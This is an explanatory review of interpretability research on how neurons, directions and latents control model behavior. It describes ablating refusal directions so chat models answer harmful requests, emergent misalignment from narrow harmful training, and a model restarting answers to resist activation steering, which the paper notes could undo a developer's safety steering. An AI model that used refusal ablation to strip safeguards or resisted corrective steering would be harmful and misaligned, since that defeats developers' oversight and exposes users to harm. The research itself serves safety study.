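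In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. This mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the team kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. The researchers concluded that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

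The experimenters chose again at each token which 8% of the neurons to keep, so a neuron that they silenced on one token could be among the strongest on the next. The result therefore doesn't mean that one fixed 8% of the neurons produces nearly all of the model's behavior. Influence can be concentrated in a few neurons at each token but spread over a large part of the network across a whole text, as in the earlier invented network, where each kind of harmful request activates its own 25 neurons.

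The number also depends on the model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models, recording how many neurons each has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models in a family need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises about 20-fold. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token:

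| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The same data can therefore support both sides, because influence becomes more concentrated as models grow if it is measured by the share of neurons that matter, but more distributed if it is measured by their number. The number is more relevant to someone who wants to inspect or change every neuron that matters. Part of the increase in number may come from the test itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms, which makes the test slightly stricter for them.

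Goodfire's 8% also leaves out the neurons in the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. According to inneratom-ai, counting these neurons raises the share kept to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons processed them. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

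The number of neurons or connections a model is found to need depends on how much error the researcher tolerates. *A Mechanistic Estimation of Computation Density in Transformer-based LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure called trace size, the number of connections between components that a model needs on a given input to reproduce its full output within a chosen error.

### Facts that many neurons share

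Researchers can keep only the strongest neurons to see how many are enough, or switch neurons off until the model makes a mistake to see how many it can do without. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship program, applied the second test to facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. For facts, then, control is distributed in the biochemical sense that losing any one contributor makes little difference.

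Yet the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader who went through them could follow how the model arrives at its answer. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the name John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

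These results show that information distributed across neurons can still be readable, although many researchers had treated "distributed" and "unreadable" as almost the same thing. The consequences for safety are mixed. An auditor could learn what a model knows from its neurons even if no single neuron stores the fact, but a developer who wants the model to lose dangerous knowledge would probably have to change many neurons and could easily miss some. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also reports that neurons can steer behavior about as well as trained methods do, so a neuron can be useful for steering even where no single neuron is necessary.

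### Why influence on the next word is not control over a behavior

Most of these studies measure how well the model predicts text or how much its next-token probabilities change, rather than behaviors such as refusing or lying. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 per token, and one token in 1,000 decides whether it refuses a request. If removing its ability to refuse raises the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.01, or 0.5%. The model could therefore pass a test that allows a 2.9% rise even if it could no longer refuse at all. Conversely, a latent that makes the letter k more likely can rank first without mattering for safety.

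The choice of test texts raises the same problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong author testingthewaters asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these, where neurons that are dispensable on ordinary text may be necessary.

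Sarkar and Deka tested how much the choice of texts matters. Marks and colleagues had earlier identified 56 latents that help the small model Pythia 70M make verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka scored all 32,768 latents in the SAE on sentences that test verb agreement, 55 of the 56 ranked in the top 5%. When they used general text, their method found only 4% of the 56. But the top 5% contained 1,639 latents, about 29 times as many as Marks and colleagues had identified. To find the latents that control refusal, a researcher would need to compute attributions on requests that the model might refuse, using an output that measures refusal, and then test the highest-ranking latents by intervening on them.

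## Removing or adding a single direction

Researchers can also test what controls refusal without first ranking neurons or latents. The simplest test is to remove one direction from the model's activations, or add it, and check whether the model refuses. These experiments provide the best evidence that a few directions can control a behavior that matters for safety.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations on harmful and harmless instructions to get many candidate directions, and kept the one that best suppressed and induced refusal on a small set of practice prompts.

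On new prompts, the unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. One direction per model worked on a hundred varied requests, which is stronger evidence than changing the reply to a single prompt, since some direction can always do that. They picked each direction for its success, so the result shows that such a direction exists, but not that comparing averages will always find one.

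Arditi and colleagues also found an exception on another set of 159 harmful requests. With its refusal direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave the harmful answer 63% of the time, but only 4% of the time when the developer's default safety instructions preceded the request. Something other than the refusal direction can therefore keep Llama 2 from complying. Qwen 7B, whose default instructions are minimal, complied 75 to 79% of the time with or without them. They suspect that the content of the instructions only partly explains the difference between the models.

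### Why adding and removing can disagree

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behavior, and removing it tests whether the behavior can occur without it. The two tests often give different results. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction that was enough, when added, to make a large model "derail". Removing it reduced the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but did not stop the derailing. The direction therefore accounts for most of the behavior, but not all of it.

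One reason for such differences is that an experimenter can increase the dose of an addition but not of a removal. Suppose that refusal depends only on the activations' value along a direction g, and that this value is a. The experimenter doesn't know g and works with another direction, v. Both have length one, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. If the activations have nothing along v except what comes from g, then

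value along g after adding αv = a + αc

value along g after removing v = a(1 − c²)

When the angle between v and g is 60°, c is 0.5. Adding v then moves the value half as far as adding g would, and doubling α makes up the difference. Removing v takes away only a quarter of the value, and removal has no coefficient like α that can be increased to compensate.

| Cosine between v and g | Effect of adding v, relative to adding g | Part of the value that removing v takes away |
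|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% |

Many directions can therefore induce a behavior when added, even if only one controls it, so finding several that work is weak evidence of several mechanisms.

Redundancy and compensation can also produce such differences. Either would explain why copying in Che and Li's direction made Llama decline, but removing it had little effect.

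*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) extends removal and addition from one direction to a group of k directions, with the usual experiments as the case k = 1. Researchers can then ask how many directions a behavior depends on instead of assuming it depends on one.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied that question in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradients, rather than comparing averages, to search for directions that meet two requirements: adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

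They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A refusal cone with N dimensions is the set of all directions

r = λ1b1 + … + λNbN, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ above 0

where b1 to bN are perpendicular to one another and every r in the set meets both requirements. In two dimensions, a cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane, and in three it is shaped like the corner of a room. The weights can't be negative because adding −b1 would work against refusal.

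Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one in turn. More of these removals failed in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest).

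Even if a single direction g controls refusal, we should expect the directions that work when added to form a cone, since every direction less than 90° from g has some effect. The removals are more informative. The squared cosines between g and five mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at least one is 0.2 or less. Removing that direction would take away at most a fifth of the value along g. If the model stops refusing anyway, either losing a fifth is enough to stop refusal or refusal depends on more than g.

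Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms by checking whether they interfere with each other. Removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. The researchers therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

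Several directions met even this condition and still suppressed refusal much more than random directions, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. Removing several together suppressed more refusals than removing one, as we would expect if each carries a different part of the mechanism. Changing the prompt could also lower the activations' cosine similarity with one of these directions, so the model can reach such states without edits to its activations.

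This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction. It doesn't show how much the model ordinarily relies on each, because a gradient search finds any direction that works. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimized all the directions for the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. Still, five directions is a small number in a space with thousands of dimensions, so control over the refusal of harmful requests looks concentrated, though in a handful of directions rather than one.

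### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Two involve things a model can't do, two involve questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one involves harmless requests that sound harmful.

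In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66°), though some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction on 200 prompts, 100 that the models should refuse and 100 that they should answer. They had chosen the prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer, so its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on both.

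Any two directions will look alike when refusal rates are close to 100%, so the weaker doses provide a better comparison. At these doses, too, refusals of both groups rose together, whichever direction was used. But how the models refused depended on the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

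The geometry above can explain why all 11 directions act like one control. At a cosine of 0.5, steering along the wrong direction has half the effect of using the right one, and stronger steering makes up for that. Removing a direction should distinguish the kinds of refusal better than adding one, and it did. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused harmful requests but still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories.

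The kinds of refusal in these models also evidently overlap much more than those in the earlier invented network, where four kinds share no neurons. Removing the average direction in that network left three quarters of the signal for each kind. In these models, removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. However, removing the safety direction alone in the same test reversed only 2% of Gemma's refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the other test, where safety refusals nearly disappeared.

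### Refusal latents

Removing a group of SAE latents gives a more detailed test than removing a direction, because researchers can remove the latents for one kind of refusal and leave those for another. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) did this in Gemma 2 9B in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as questions about its hidden instructions. For each kind, they picked the 250 latents, out of about 16,000, whose activity differed most between those prompts and ordinary questions.

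| Latents removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about itself refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 for harmful requests | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 for questions about itself | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Each group of latents affected mainly its own kind of refusal, which would be surprising if a single mechanism produced both. But the test used only 10 to 20 prompts per kind, and the 35% is misleading. A second measure, which distinguished outright refusals from evasive answers, showed that the model had mostly switched from refusing to evading and revealed little more than before.

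Neither group of latents came close to controlling refusal by itself. Without the 250 latents for harmful requests, the model still refused more than half of those requests. When Khindkar and Povarova set these latents to their usual values for harmful requests, the model refused only 8 of 50 ordinary questions. The other group induced 7 refusals, and random latents induced none in 150 trials. The effects may be modest partly because they chose the latents by differences in activity, a form of correlation, which Guo and colleagues found to be a poor guide to influence.

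Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used attribution and found stronger effects with far fewer latents. They looked for latents that matter for refusing seven kinds of harmful request in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were identified for all seven kinds. Steering against these shared latents weakened refusal more than steering against latents specific to one kind of request, even for requests of that kind.

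Yeo and colleagues explain this by a sequence inside the model, in which latents that represent a particular harm, such as violence or drugs, activate the shared refusal latents, which lead to the refusal. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by about half in both models, compared with 5% and 19% for random latents. Control can thus be distributed where the model recognizes harm but concentrated where it turns that into a refusal. However, the search was biased toward this result because it considered only latents that point roughly along the refusal direction, which excluded latents that affect refusal in some other way.

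A refusal direction may also control something narrower than the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova added the refusal direction for harmful requests while the model was declining questions about itself. The model kept declining, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a similar limit for questions that a model can't answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the author found three directions, 50 to 81° apart, and pushing the activations along any of them made the model begin most of its wrong answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings turned into full refusals, and the model went on to answer in the rest. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations also led to full refusals about a third of the time. In this model, the directions seem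 to control how the reply begins and to affect the rest only through that opening.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Refusal is a narrow behavior with a recognizable form, so it may be unusually easy to control. Emergent misalignment is a harder test. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Other narrow training data, such as bad medical advice, have the same effect.

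In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most after the harmful training, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

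The other nine latents also had effects, and several relate to sarcasm. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas a latent for satire did reduce accuracy. Models trained on different data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent reproduced any model's pattern of misbehavior. Control over misalignment is therefore concentrated in that ten latents out of 2.1 million can have large effects, but it isn't confined to one latent. Since Wang and colleagues steered with only 1,000 latents, they may have missed influential ones whose activity rose less.

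When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The latent is therefore useful as a warning sign, but its activity alone evidently doesn't determine the model's behavior.

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require a persona. Because a model's features overlap, training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbors, in proportion to their similarity. If some neighbors are harmful, the model becomes more harmful in general. If this explanation is right, many features should change together.

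### Whether different kinds of training lead to the same direction

If all emergent misalignment depended on one direction, a developer could watch for that direction or suppress it, whatever had caused the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful data had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. A 2026 paper from the same group, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, adds that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, but that the solution that produces broad misalignment is more stable and efficient. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the changes to the models' weights are similar too.

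The similarity extends to components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

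| Training data | Misaligned replies, unchanged model | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Training had altered the attention heads and neurons throughout the network, yet restoring five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in two copies and two fifths in the third. These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. The remaining misalignment must come from other heads or from the neurons, which this experiment did not restore.

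These three datasets are all harmful, but they also share a format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this format matters. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine in a Qwen model to 0.46, even though the content was the same.

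Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned replies from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. A developer who assumes that misalignment has the same direction in every model could therefore make a model more misaligned by removing the wrong one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. It also found that how quickly misalignment disappears under further training can depend on something as superficial as the length of the training replies.

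*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of adding and removing directions. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful training, on the same replies twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. A small group of directions captured most of this difference in four unrelated domains.

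Adding these directions to the original model produced more misalignment as the dose increased, up to 45% of replies, compared with 28% for a model that had undergone harmful training. But when Nadaf removed the directions from the trained model as it generated replies, its misalignment fell by only 36%, with a 95% interval of 17 to 52%. The directions are therefore sufficient to cause misalignment, but Nadaf's data don't establish whether the misalignment left after removal follows other routes or whether the removal was too weak.

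Removing the same directions throughout the harmful training had a much larger effect. The model gave no misaligned replies, compared with 28% when random directions were removed. These directions are evidently necessary for the training to create the misalignment, even though the finished model can express most of it without them. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Nadaf may therefore have removed the capacity to play a reckless adviser at all, and not specifically the tendency to generalize from bad advice to other misbehavior.

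## How the rest of the network responds to an intervention

When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a finished model, almost two thirds of its misalignment remained, possibly because later layers compensated by changing what they add to the residual stream. Researchers call this compensation self-repair when it follows an ablation. It makes it harder to measure a part's control over behavior by removing that part, because the change in the output combines the part's own contribution with the response of everything after it.

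### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues reported the first case in 2022, in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like "After Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", which should continue with "Anna". A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name into the prediction. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads in later layers, which they called backup name movers, contributed more to predicting the name and partly compensated for the ablation.

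McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted word while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when the later layers' outputs can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output should also damage whatever depends on that layer.

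When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, the rest of the network compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The late neuron layers, which normally lower the score of the word the model is about to predict, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of producing backup heads, can't be the whole explanation.

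In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They measured self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that isn't lost when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and ablation sometimes improved the prediction. They attributed roughly 30% of self-repair to normalization, which amplifies the rest of the residual stream when an ablation reduces the stream's norm. A few neurons in the last layer accounted for much of the remainder, but these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

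They also gave an example of how a neuron can appear to compensate. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If someone deletes the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. Another part of the network appears to have replaced 0.7 of the loss, although no part has started to do anything new.

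A real backup would produce the same result. If the later component adds nothing while the first is intact and adds 0.7 once the first is deleted, the score again falls by 0.3. A single deletion therefore can't show whether the later component is a backup or one that normally counteracts the first. To tell them apart, a researcher has to weaken the first component gradually and measure how the later one responds.

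### A dose scale for ablations

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers recorded the verdict margin, which is the average score of the words for the correct verdict minus the average for the words for the wrong one.

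They measured interventions on a neuron in units of the difference between the two statements:

activation = midpoint + dose × (normal value − partner's value) / 2

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, so the neuron no longer gives later layers any information about which statement the model has read. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, its value on the false statement.

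The usual kinds of ablation apply quite different doses. Setting the example neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes well past a reversal, and +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose of about 0 overall, but the dose on a single pair can be large if its two activations are close together. In the experiments it reached a magnitude of 5.1. Copying the activation from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose of about +1 or −1, with roughly equal probability. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron by different methods may therefore disagree about its importance because they applied different doses.

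Each model had one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core. Reversing the core (a dose of −1) cut the verdict margin by more than half in all four models:

| Model | Neurons in the core | Fall in the margin when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 56.6% |

This is a high concentration of influence for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. But the percentages come from reversing the core's signal, which does more than remove it. If the margin falls steadily as the dose goes from +1 to −1, removing the signal (a dose of 0) would reduce the margin by roughly a quarter, about half as much as reversing it. Even with the core fully reversed, the margin on average still favored the correct verdict, so other parts of the network must support it too.

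### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues then looked at how other units respond when the core changes. They searched the models' weights for neurons, and for directions that attention heads write to, that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". They fixed this list before applying any doses. For each unit, they held the core at a given dose and measured how much the verdict margin fell when they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement. This fall is the unit's contribution, E, which is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it.

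Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core's signal. If γ is negative, the unit's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the unit passes on some of the core's signal, and they call it a relay.

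One neuron in Mistral's last layers shows how this works. On true statements its own term is −0.40 and its γ is also −0.40. In the untouched model the law gives

E = −0.40 + (−0.40) × 1 = −0.80

so the neuron opposes the correct verdict, even though the model gets the answer right. At a dose of 0 the opposition halves to −0.40, and at −1 it disappears. The measured values at the two ends were −0.77 and 0.02. Someone who saw only those two values might conclude that the neuron had compensated for the damage to the core. But the intermediate doses show that its opposition shrinks in step with the core's signal. The law predicts −0.60 at a dose of +½ and −0.20 at −½, and the measurements differed from the line by only about 2% of the neuron's full range.

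A counterweight can support the verdict overall. One attention-head direction in Mistral has an own term of 0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it supports the correct verdict in the untouched model and supports it more as the core's signal weakens. Such a unit resembles a backup, except that it is already active before any intervention.

Of the 81 units that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. This shows only that they respond to the core, not that their response is linear. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for the rest of the network, since the researchers picked units that affect words about truth.

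Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it to three doses and then measuring the responses at half doses. The line explained 65 to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of a unit's range. A curve through the same three points predicted them better still, so the line is a good approximation but not exact. The responses also level off beyond a dose of −1. Even so, a component that stayed inactive until the core failed would respond very differently.

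Ahmad and colleagues checked several other explanations. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This doesn't contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because reversing a neuron doesn't shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does. The same units also responded in the versions of the models from before chat training, so chat training didn't create the counterweights. The size of γ tends to be larger when the direction the core writes to is closely aligned with a unit's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but this alignment doesn't indicate whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay.

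They then returned to the name movers in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the heads. Ten of the known heads come after the two name movers used as the core. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights, and Wang and colleagues had classified five of the seven as backups. So at least some of the original backup heads were already responding to the name movers in the untouched model. One head had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Earlier research had found that this head suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting.

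These results don't rule out real backups elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues studied one word of the answer on one task, plus the test in GPT-2. They say that a unit that doesn't respond in the untouched model but activates after an ablation would contradict their account.

### How γ compares with an elasticity

In metabolic control analysis, an elasticity measures how strongly one reaction's rate responds to a metabolite. Similarly, γ measures how strongly one unit's contribution responds to the core. Both exist before any intervention, and the sign of each shows whether the response offsets a change or passes it on. An enzyme has less control over the flux when its own product strongly inhibits it. Likewise, a core neuron with strong counterweights has less control over the verdict than its direct effect suggests.

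γ differs from an elasticity, which assumes that everything else stays constant, because γ includes the responses of all the units between the core and the one being measured. For example, one head in GPT-2 had a curved, weak response to the name movers, with a fitted slope of −0.07. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the strong suppressing head, through which much of the signal had been passing, the response became a nearly straight line with a slope of −0.27. In contrast, fixing the activity of one enzyme would not change another enzyme's elasticity, provided that the metabolite concentrations stayed the same.

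γ also depends on the task, because the dose scale comes from the difference between true and false statements. And no counterpart of the connectivity theorem ties the γ values together, so a researcher who knows every γ for a core still can't calculate how much control each unit has.

### Restarting an answer during steering

Counterweights act while the model computes its next word, but a model can also respond to an intervention after it has written something, because it reads its own text as it continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues observed this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) when they steered Llama 3.3 70B toward topics unrelated to the question. For example, they asked it to explain how to calculate probability while steering it with a latent for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait,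 I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although they were still steering it on every word.

The researchers used 38 questions and adjusted each latent's strength so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance, compared with an average of about 90 without steering. Another language model graded the answers and counted a restart only when it was explicit in the text. Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% of all steered answers the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering.

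McKenzie and colleagues looked for latents that might cause the restarts and found 26 that respond differently to answers that match the question and answers that don't. Ablating all 26 reduced the share of answers with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%, while ablating random latents with similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts. The effect also appeared on 20 new questions. The 26 latents contribute to the restarts, but three quarters of the restarts don't depend on them. About half of the latents are more active on relevant text and half on irrelevant text, and on the new questions, ablating either half reduced successful restarts by a similar amount. This is hard to explain if the latents only detect off-topic answers. The researchers chose the latents by differences in activity rather than by attribution, so a different set might have had a larger effect.

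Reading irrelevant text is enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the beginnings of steered answers. It restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half for the steered model. Continued steering therefore seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

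The improvement in relevance after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale. Text with no relevant opening scored 8.7, text that continued a relevant opening written without steering scored 30.4, and text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from a change inside the model that helps it stay on topic.

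### Protection or obstruction

Resistance like this could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish a helpful intervention from a hostile one, so the resistance could also undo steering that a developer uses to make the model more honest or cautious.

At a success rate of 3.8%, self-correction would fail to stop an attacker on most attempts, and a developer's steering would usually still work. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts to 31.7% and successful restarts to 14.8%. Training the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

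McKenzie and colleagues also left out the more abstract latents, because models struggle to recognize their effects as abnormal. An answer about body positions is obviously wrong for a question about probability, but a slightly dishonest answer may look reasonable. If models restart mainly because they notice from their own text that something has gone wrong, restarts may do little against subtle manipulation, and they may also not interfere with most safety steering. This experiment can't show whether that is so, because the researchers didn't steer toward harmful content or honesty. A developer who relies on steering should therefore check whole answers, since a test of the next word would miss a later restart.

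### What compensation does to measurements of control

Whether an ablation understates a component's normal role depends on how the network compensates. For example, the earlier component adds 1 to a score. In one network, a second component always cancels 70% of that. In another, a backup component adds 0.7, but only when the first component is completely removed.

| Change to the component | Loss with the counterweight | Loss with the standby |
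|---|---|---|
| Weakened by 1% | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Weakened by half | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Removed | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the counterweight, small changes and removal give the same result. The component has a direct effect of 1 but a total effect of only 0.3, and ablation measures the total effect correctly. With the standby, ablation is misleading because it lowers the score by only 0.3, although under normal conditions the score depends on the component more than three times as strongly. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by testing interventions of several strengths, but not by removal alone.

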